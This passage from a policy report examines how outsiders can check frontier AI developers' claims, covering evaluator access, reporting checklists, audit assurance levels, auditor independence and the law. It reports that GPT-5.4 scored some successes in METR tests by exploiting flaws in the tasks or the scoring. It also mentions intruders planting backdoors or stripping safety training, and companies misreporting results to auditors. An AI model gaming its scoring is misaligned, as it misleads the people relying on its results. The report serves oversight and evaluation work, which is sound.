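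Some information could also help criminals. A model that never refuses could assist with a cyberattack, and a transcript of a biology test may name specific pathogens. Details of a filter's weak points would help anyone trying to get past it.

Finally, employees have to spend time setting up the access, supervising it and answering questions, and a longer evaluation may delay a release.

The RUSI task force rated how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. It rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, since an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training. It rated the risk of theft as high for reading the internals and medium for ordinary queries. The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls "merely indicative", and most of its examples come from outside model evaluation. Google, which has an interest in how much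 access evaluators get, supported the project, though the task force also included evaluators and academics.

| Worry | Safeguard | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The evaluator works through a restricted interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Yes, for fine-tuning and word probabilities; white-box versions are largely untried on closed models |
| Trade secrets in documents | Evaluators read on site, on company equipment, under confidentiality agreements | Yes; METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment and workspace |
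| Dangerous information | Vetting of staff, session logs, redaction, and deadlines for reporting dangerous findings to the developer | Yes, though it depends on people following the rules |
| Stolen or forgotten accounts | Hardware keys and log-ins that expire automatically | Yes |
| Staff time | A single contact person and standard terms | Partly; a contact person is easy to appoint, but standard terms are still new |
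| Secrets on both sides | Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs | Not yet at the scale of a frontier model |

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could, in principle, let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer learns the result without seeing the questions. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a program can run on data that the program's owner never sees. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Charnock and colleagues report that these tools are still too inefficient for very large computations, and that enclaves still need everyone involved to be online at the same time.

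Until these tools mature, most safeguards will protect the developer but somewhat weaken the evaluation. The RUSI paper recommends interfaces tailored to a defined task, along with reviews of the evaluator's queries. An evaluator confined to an agreed task cannot follow up unexpected results, which may be the most valuable ones an outsider finds. To reduce this problem, the two sides could agree in advance on how the evaluator can ask for wider access and how quickly the developer must answer. A developer who reads the queries also learns the test questions, so it could let only a security team, and not the people who train models, read the logs.

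Charnock and colleagues judge that developers can clearly provide AL2, and the record supports them, since companies have already offered each main part of AL2 to someone, though not all together. There is less experience with white-box access, but an evaluator working in the developer's office on its machines could study activations without taking anything away. The main obstacle to white-box access is supervision and engineering time, not missing technology.

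### The same problem in a laboratory

Laboratories have trade secrets too, but outsiders can check a diagnostic test without learning most of them. An inspector can read the laboratory's records on the premises, and a proficiency testing programme can score the laboratory's answers without finding out how the test works. The few results the programme receives would not let it rebuild the test, whereas a large number of answers from an AI model can help to train a competing model.

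Known samples also serve a more limited purpose in a laboratory. By the same arithmetic as before, five correct results in a row rule out only error rates above 45%. That result would be useless for bounding the probability of a rare catastrophe, but the main evidence for the test's accuracy should be in the laboratory's validation records, which cover many more specimens and which an inspector can ask to see.

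AI evaluators have mostly had access to models but not to developers' internal test records. Charnock and colleagues reserve full internal test reports and transcripts for AL3, which also includes white-box access, but a developer can share a report without exposing the model's weights. They accept that a company may offer more of one kind of access than another. Combining AL3's information with AL2's model access would be closer to a laboratory inspection than any of the three levels as written. METR's work at Anthropic, which included documents, questions and interviews, is already a step in that direction.

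However, the records have to be complete. Theranos deleted data points, which would have misled an inspector who read only the final results, and a summary that omits some of a developer's test results could mislead an evaluator in the same way. This is fairly simple to prevent in AI, because software can log every run automatically and the developer can store the logs where the staff who ran the tests cannot edit them.

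## What must be published for others to repeat and judge a result?

Most people who rely on an AI score never see the developer's logs and must judge the score from what the developer publishes, which is usually too little even to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed for a rerun. For a simple question set, the only settings required were the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

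When developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none. These figures may understate what developers disclose, because the collection draws heavily on leaderboards and the output of testing software, and could miss a setting that appears only in the text of a system card. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

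### Three ways to repeat a result

| Check | What outsiders do | What they need | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Run the developer's own code on the same model and tasks | The model version, tasks, code, prompts and settings | The report is wrong, luck played a part, or the model has changed |
| Reproduction | Write new code that follows the published method | The model version, the tasks, and a description of the method and scoring precise enough to rebuild them | The score depended on something in the original code that nobody described |
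| New tasks | Test the same ability on tasks the developer has never seen | Access to the model, a definition of the ability, and an account of how the developer chose the original tasks | The claim was too broad, or the original tasks had leaked |

Rerunning the developer's code is the easiest check to pass, since a bug in the code will produce the same wrong score again. Testing on new tasks reveals more and requires less from the developer. Wong and colleagues needed none of Epic's code to find that its sepsis model did poorly on Michigan's patients. But a score on new tasks may be lower because the tasks are harder, so it helps to know how well people did on both the old and new tasks.

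### What to report, and why

An AI result needs at least the following information:

- The exact model version. Developers change models without changing their names, and the o3 that the public received was not the o3 that OpenAI had tested.
- The prompts, word for word where possible. A model that misreads an unclear instruction may fail a task it could do.
- The tools and the surrounding software, often called the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier steps, which kept the relevant details available.
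- The computing effort per task. The playbook also cites AISI tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%.
- The number of attempts at each task, and whether one success is enough.
- The scoring rule, and who or what applies it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite research in which AI markers recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. Anthropic had one Claude model mark another's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, though an exam with short, fixed answers leaves less room for such favouritism.
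- Every task left out, with the reason. Dropping broken tasks is reasonable and dropping failed ones is not, but without a list readers cannot tell which the developer did.
- The uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% is not clearly better.
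- Whether safeguards were on or off. Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depended heavily on how testers treated the questions its safeguards blocked.
- Every run of the test, including abandoned ones, because the best of several runs flatters the model.

Anyone who publishes a confidence interval also needs to state which uncertainty it covers. An interval that accounts only for variation between repeated runs of the same questions is usually narrower than one that accounts for variation across similar questions the model has not seen. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance.

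Publishing the result on each task, as well as the total, lets readers compare models more precisely. Suppose two models score 83% and 87% on the same 300 questions. Based on the totals alone, the gap could easily be due to chance. But suppose the second model solved 14 questions that the first missed, and missed only two that the first solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

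### One claim, rewritten

"The model scores 85%" gives a stranger nothing to check. With invented details, a checkable version might read:

> Model M, version of 4 May 2026, solved 204 of 240 programming tasks (85%) from Benchmark B, version 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for similar tasks is 80% to 89%. The model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of two million tokens and one hour. Version 3.1 of an open-source harness gave it a command line but no internet access. Safeguards were off. A task counted as solved if the model's program passed all the benchmark's hidden tests. We left out 10 of the benchmark's 250 tasks because files were missing, and the appendix lists them. Counting them as failures gives 82%. We ran the benchmark four times, changing the prompts between runs, and the first three runs scored 78%, 80% and 83%. Our website has the prompts, the code and the log of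 every attempt.

Unlike the short version, the longer one shows that the developer improved its prompts on the same tasks it used for the final score, so part of the rise from 78% to 85% may not carry over to other tasks. An outsider could now try the final prompts on new tasks. The longer version still does not establish that the original tasks were absent from the training data.

### STREAM, OpenAI's playbook and STARD

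STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks that test chemical and biological skills. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat that a test is meant to help assess, how its makers built and scored it, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For elicitation, listing the methods and tools earns half a point, while a full point requires much more detail, including limits on computing effort and, if possible, example prompts.

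STREAM's most valuable criteria concern which results would have changed the developer's conclusions. For full credit, a report must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those ranges before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored below 60% would very probably lack expert-level skill, while a model that scored higher would need more testing. The report must also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements among them. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can still earn full marks if it describes the test fully.

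In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI tells outside evaluators to begin by naming the kind of claim they are testing, because each kind needs a different setup. Evaluators measuring what a model can do should use the strongest credible harness and budget. Those comparing models should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance, and those testing a safeguard should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could manage. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators should report the score as a lower bound.

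Under the playbook, evaluators should also check whether successes and failures are genuine. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. For repeated attempts, OpenAI suggests considering the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A hacking method that works 2% of the time at $50 an attempt costs about $2,500 per success, which a criminal might be willing to pay.

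OpenAI is setting terms for the people who check its work. Its closing list of what reports should disclose omits statistical uncertainty, discarded runs and the evaluator's funding, and makes every item subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

STARD, the equivalent checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, first appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the current 30 items. Researchers must report whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance, whether the people reading the test already knew the diagnosis, and how they handled unclear or missing results. They must also give the study's registration number.

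*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, published in 2025, adapts the STARD guideline to diagnostic AI. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the software version, how any independent test data differ from the training data, commercial interests, and whether the system's outputs remain available for audit. The guideline does not cover general-purpose models.

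| Item | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and setup | Yes | Yes | Yes, in enough detail to replicate |
| Computing budget | For full credit | Yes | No equivalent |
| Tasks or patients left out | For full credit | Only where a validity check changed the scoring | Yes, with a diagram |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Not on the list | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | No equivalent |
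| Plans registered in advance | Only for the scores that would change the conclusion | Not on the list | Yes |
| Every run made | No | No | No, though registration helps |
| Funding | Only the developer's part in building the test | Not on the list | Yes |

Agents and safeguards have the least guidance, though they are where it would be most useful. STREAM v1 covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology. NAAIMES excludes safeguard tests from its July 2026 guidance and refers readers to other sources for problems specific to testing agents.

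### How three system cards scored

Three of STREAM's creators applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that, on their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. On another test, OpenAI met 8 of 22.

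At least one company had partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary, so much of the missing information would have been easy to supply. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions.

The omissions could change a reader's view of the risk. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version that requires picking every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and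 o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that had not shown up in the easier format. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but its readers could not have known how much the format mattered.

These scores cover only three reports, which predate STREAM and come from companies that were already unusually open. The researchers thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

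### Whether checklists improve reporting

Checklists have slightly improved reporting in diagnostic research. Evaluations of the 2003 version of STARD found an average gain of 1.4 checklist items, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. Later, *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined a radiology journal that encouraged authors to follow STARD, and *Has the quality of reporting improved* (2023), by the same group, examined one that required it.

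| Journal | Policy | Items reported in 2015 (of 29) | In 2019 | Studies with a diagram of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *European Radiology* | Encouraged from 2017 | 15.1 (mean) | 16.3 (mean) | 21%, then 50% |
| *Radiology* | Required from 2016 | 18.0 (median) | 19.5 (median) | 38%, then 96% |

The mean rose by 2.2 items where the checklist was compulsory and by 1.2 where it was optional, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study had a comparison journal without a checklist policy, so reporting might have improved without one. An earlier study, *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that adherence rose after 2003 for two kinds of heart scan but stayed at about 72% for the third.

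The diagram was the clearest success, perhaps because an editor can quickly see whether it is there. Yet in 2019 only three of the 27 *Radiology* studies included a table comparing test results with true diagnoses, which would let readers recalculate the accuracy. Authors can apparently submit a compulsory checklist without reporting everything it lists. A checklist for AI reports would probably need someone to compare each answer with the report and send incomplete reports back.

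### Retired models, secret questions and dangerous details

A version number is little use once the developer has withdrawn that version. An archived snapshot solves this by preserving the model together with its standing instructions, safety filters and harness. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model is expensive, because the developer must keep suitable hardware available and protect the old model from theft. A developer could limit the cost by promising to run the snapshot for outside checkers on request for only a few years. If the model's weights are public, anyone can keep a copy.

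Repeating a result may require more than a snapshot of the tested model. If another model marked the answers, checkers need a snapshot of that model too, and if the task involved browsing, they need copies of the web pages. They also need assurance that the archived snapshot is of the right model. At release, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A third party with access to the archived files could later recompute the hash and check that it matches.

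Secret questions prevent contamination but also stop outsiders from repeating the test. ISED recommends that an impartial third party hold back some of the questions and compare a model's scores on the secret and public ones. A much lower score on the secret questions would suggest that the model had learned the public ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US government has started a similar programme, which tests models on data they have not seen and will focus first on models that handle images as well as text. The holder of a secret set can still publish the number of questions, their writers' qualifications and a sample question. It could also release the whole set once it has a replacement, so that others can find errors in the answer key and correct past scores.

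Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard. ISED suggests separate levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, which needs the full findings to fix the problem. STREAM gives credit for information that a developer withholds for security reasons if an independent party has seen it and the report includes that party's statement. A developer can also black out part of an example. McCaslin and colleagues show a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the method removed. Readers can still see how complex the task is, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty on the test.

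Readers of a public summary have to trust whoever reviewed the full version, so the reviewer should state what they examined. "We reviewed the elicitation" could mean an hour with a slide deck or a week with the logs. METR's review of Anthropic's redactions for Claude Opus 4.6 was more useful because METR named the criteria it had applied.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematics is the extreme case, because outsiders can check a result completely without access to the model. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on the model version, the prompts or the number of failed attempts. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof was checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, which according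 to Scientific American all but guarantees that it is correct. Anyone who has the Lean file can run the check again. An expert must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the proof makes no extra assumptions, but this is far less work than checking the whole argument by hand.

To judge a claim about the AI, readers need to know how much people helped, how many attempts failed, and how many other problems the model tried without success. A Lean file doesn't contain this information. Quanta Magazine calls OpenAI's agents autonomous, but a Lean file cannot confirm that, because it would look the same if a mathematician had suggested the key idea. A company that solved one problem out of a hundred could also publish the same proof as a company that solved the only problem it tried.

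Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began work on its Navier–Stokes proof after learning of a method he and a colleague were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the company's start date as 1 September, a week before the announcement. Dated logs of the prompts and of what the agents read could help settle such a dispute, and a trusted outsider could inspect them if they were too sensitive to publish.

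People can also help after the model has finished. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts said a different proof would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the AI's work. If OpenAI published the raw output beside the edited version, readers could judge how much the editing contributed.

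## Who should do the checking, and what keeps them independent?

Developers, private auditors, government institutes, or researchers who test without asking permission could check claims about a frontier model. Nearly all outside evaluators with more access than the public rely on the developer for that access, and many also rely on the developer for money.

### Four possible checkers

The case for developers testing their own models is that their staff know how they trained the model, can test unfinished versions at once, and need not send secrets outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes this case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which holds that outside assessments complement internal testing but do not replace it. The paper gives outsiders three jobs: confirming the developer's work, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying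 expertise the company lacks. The last is useful but isn't an independent check, because a biologist who helps design the company's test is working for the company.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is the strongest example in favor of developers testing their own models. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a criminal could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. Their advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. But as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, a review of methods cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests. The developer also decides when an outside check is appropriate, and employees who find a serious danger may have to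 delay their employer's product.

*Frontier AI Auditing* prefers private auditors under public supervision. It argues that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, while unsupervised auditors may approve whatever their clients do. Private firms and nonprofits would therefore do the audits, and a separate body would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and withdraw bad auditors' credentials. The model for this body is the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company. Dividing the work would also stop any one institution from controlling all the evidence about AI.

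Some supporters of this plan have a stake in it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder. Several of the paper's other authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits.

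Government institutes don't need fees from developers and can use classified information about weapons. Britain's AISI, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is far larger than METR or Apollo Research. Institutes can also help other evaluators, and UK AISI describes the international network's 2026 guidance as support for them. But politicians can change an institute's purpose. In June 2025 the US government remade its AI Safety Institute as the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Abdu and Jacobs recount. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), later said that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of evaluation. Readers in other countries might reasonably want a second opinion on the centre's verdict about an American model.

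Researchers who test without permission are the only checkers whom the company cannot choose or brief. They are especially useful for testing whether a company notices and stops misuse by ordinary customers, because an invited evaluator with a special account may get special treatment, much as laboratories took more care over blood samples they knew were tests. But a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to break its safeguards, so a researcher risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reported after a workshop in October 2024 that software security had legal protections and rewards for people who find flaws, but general-purpose AI did not yet.

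A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, not to punish good-faith testing that follows certain rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that it cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. It would protect only testers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Testers would have to show that they had met these conditions only if a dispute arose, which should let them work unannounced. Developers could write this promise into their terms without waiting for a law. It would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records, so an auditor or a government institute would still have to check claims about those.

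### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's value depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses this to grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The access levels AL1 to AL3 are separate and describe only what a developer provides. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors do | What they still take on trust | Cost | When feasible |
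|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, read selected documents, interview key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | The parts they sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
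| AAL-3, high | Monitor training and deployment for years, with full access to models | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify the hardware, inspect sites without warning, use several separate teams | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers did not know about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

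Suppose a company says it tested a model for hacking skills before release and found nothing alarming. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on the model and read the company's account of its safeguards. They can find a dangerous skill that shows up under standard methods, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not a second model that the company never mentioned. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

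AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the hacking tests, read the release checklist, and compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results if the auditors choose what to sample, but a company that picked the tests could leave out every test it had misreported. If a company ran 200 tests and misreported ten, auditors who reran 20 at random would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and those who reran 40 would have a 90% chance.

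AAL-3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so auditors who can account for how the company used its chips can detect a major undisclosed training run. At this level, someone other than the company must also pay the auditors. A very skilled deceiver might still tamper with the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 auditors assume that the company will try that. They verify the hardware that produces the logs, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. In the paper, AAL-4 is meant for uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

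The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's team inside Anthropic now has access that resembles AAL-2. But AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and accreditation was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are better read as hopes than as forecasts, because they depended on large investments starting soon.

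### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators and companies

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators whose founding members include METR, AVERI and the research organisation RAND. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AEF-1 places duties on both evaluators and companies. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay must not depend on what they find. Companies must let evaluators choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure, instead of just having them confirm the company's approach. Their agreement should spell out each side's rights and how the evaluator may use what it learns. Readers should be able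 to find out who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules leave large gaps. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. A charity belonging to the company's investor, the siblings' father, funds the organisation. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

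The example shows what the rules might allow, not that any evaluator has behaved this way. Some of the gaps are hard to close, because excluding everyone who recently worked for a developer would remove much of the available expertise. But AEF-1 would be stronger if it banned evaluators from discussing a job with a company while evaluating it, and such a ban would exclude hardly anyone.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside companies should have full editorial control and no other significant business with frontier AI companies. It also asks each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ.

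### How evaluators lose their independence

An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to please the client, even when the fee is fixed. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment or help with the cost of using its models, though some decline. The company never makes payment depend on the results, which removes the direct financial incentive to report favorable ones, but assessors may still hope for future work. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a possible threat to the firm's independence. To keep every client below 15%, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and seven is a large share of all frontier developers.

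Developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator or independent body would use to pay auditors. Insurers could also pay them, since an insurer that covers AI risks loses money when an auditor underestimates those risks.

A company that chooses its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their errors are independent. A company that hired all five to evaluate an unsafe system would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable report, and could publish only that. Having an outside body assign the evaluator would prevent this.

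The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors, while others were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show the effect of random assignment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than an evaluator's judgement about an AI model.

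An evaluator who refuses payment still needs access to the company's next model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing today's findings. A contract guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator reports, would reduce that pressure. Several evaluators at each company would also help, since the others might notice if the company dropped one after a critical report.

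The company may also set the audit's scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve a low-risk public product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The auditors' findings would be true, but readers could easily take them as a verdict on the whole company. Auditors therefore need the freedom to widen the audit when they find something odd, and their report should list what they left out and why.

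Control over publication may matter most, because it can undo every other protection. OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Both aims are reasonable, but the contract excerpts OpenAI published give it broader power than those aims require. One excerpt lets assessors publish research only with OpenAI's written approval and does not limit the company's reasons for refusing. It also treats an unreleased model's outputs, and any work the assessor created by using the model, as confidential. Another makes the agreement's terms confidential.

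Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the public version. An assessor under those terms could repeat a worrying test after release and publish the result, but too late to influence the decision to release. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review, so it does approve some, but outsiders cannot tell how many it refused or changed. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, because such terms are rarely made public.

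Under a right to publish, the company would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and identify secrets. The evaluator would then decide what to publish, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes, which suggests that developers can accept such a rule.

Disclosing financial ties supports these remedies but can't replace them, since readers who know about a conflict still have to guess how much it affected the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of auditors' interests and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Lead auditors would not be allowed to hold shares in the company they audit. Recent employees could still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction, which would keep their skills available.

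### What laboratory accreditation can teach

Private accreditors already check American laboratories under public supervision. CMS approves accreditors whose standards are at least as strict as CLIA's, and laboratories choose and pay their accreditor. Accreditors therefore have much the same reason to be lenient as AI auditors do, so CMS's own inspections of laboratories they have passed are an important safeguard.

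CMS must review a laboratory accreditor when the laboratories whose serious deficiencies it missed reach 20% of all those inspected. If only 15% of laboratories had serious deficiencies, an accreditor could miss every one of them without triggering a mandatory review. It would be better to measure the share of deficient laboratories that the accreditor missed, and a supervisor of AI auditors should use this kind of measure instead of copying the CMS threshold. A second team could repeat a sample of AI audits with the same access, and the supervisor could publish the share of serious problems that each auditor missed.

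The FDA keeps more control in its third-party review programme. Makers of certain lower-risk devices can hire an FDA-accredited organisation to review their 510(k) applications. New York State's health department, which has long reviewed LDTs, became an accredited reviewer in 2017. The reviewer recommends a decision, but the FDA makes it, so a lenient reviewer cannot put a device on the market alone. But the FDA still needs enough experts to judge the recommendations, and the programme saves little time if they repeat the whole review.

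For medical AI, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has promoted a network of assurance laboratories that would test AI tools on patient data before hospitals relied on them. With records from many hospitals, such laboratories might have discovered early that the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied greatly between hospitals. But some of the coalition's members develop medical AI themselves, so a laboratory run by one of them could judge its own product or a competitor's. Each hospital would also still need to test the tool on its own patients.

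### Scarce experts, delay, cost and empty formality

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. That is probably enough for the lower assurance levels. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people four months, auditing ten developers once a year would occupy about 27 full-time staff. Permanent AAL-3 teams of 20 at the same ten companies would need 200 people, perhaps most of the field. The shortage is therefore a good reason to postpone the highest levels, but not auditing altogether. The paper suggests training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

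Delay is a problem if auditors start from scratch at each release. But they can do much of their work earlier, because a company's security and decision-making change more slowly than its models. Auditors could examine these once or twice a year and test only what is new at each release. Software could monitor the system for later changes, and the audit's conclusions would lapse if the company altered the system substantially. A company that replaces its models every few months would still have to allow time for testing each one.

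Cost matters much more to small developers. An AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 6% to 12% of a $5 million annual budget but about 0.01% of a $5 billion one. Limiting compulsory audits to companies near the frontier would spare most small firms, and a common fund could charge developers according to their revenue. But a small company can build a dangerous model, particularly one that specialises in biology, so exemptions should not be based on size alone.

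The history of financial auditing supports the fear that audits will become a formality. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some auditors were rubber-stamping their clients' work before the 2008 financial crisis. The paper describes an "expectations gap" in which the public thinks an audit guarantees that there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AAL-1 report could create the same false confidence, since auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them. Personal responsibility may help. The paper cites a British study in which audits improved after lead auditors had to sign their findings.

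The danger may grow as audits become mandatory. California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a law shielded companies that passed an audit from lawsuits. Companies would then have a strong reason to lobby for easy audits, and people harmed by a model could lose their chance to challenge the audit result in court.

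## What does the law now require of AI developers?

The main laws on frontier AI, in the European Union, California and New York, leave developers to test their own models and report the results. None requires a regulator's approval before release. Only the EU's rules come close to requiring outside evaluation, and they do so through a voluntary code.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

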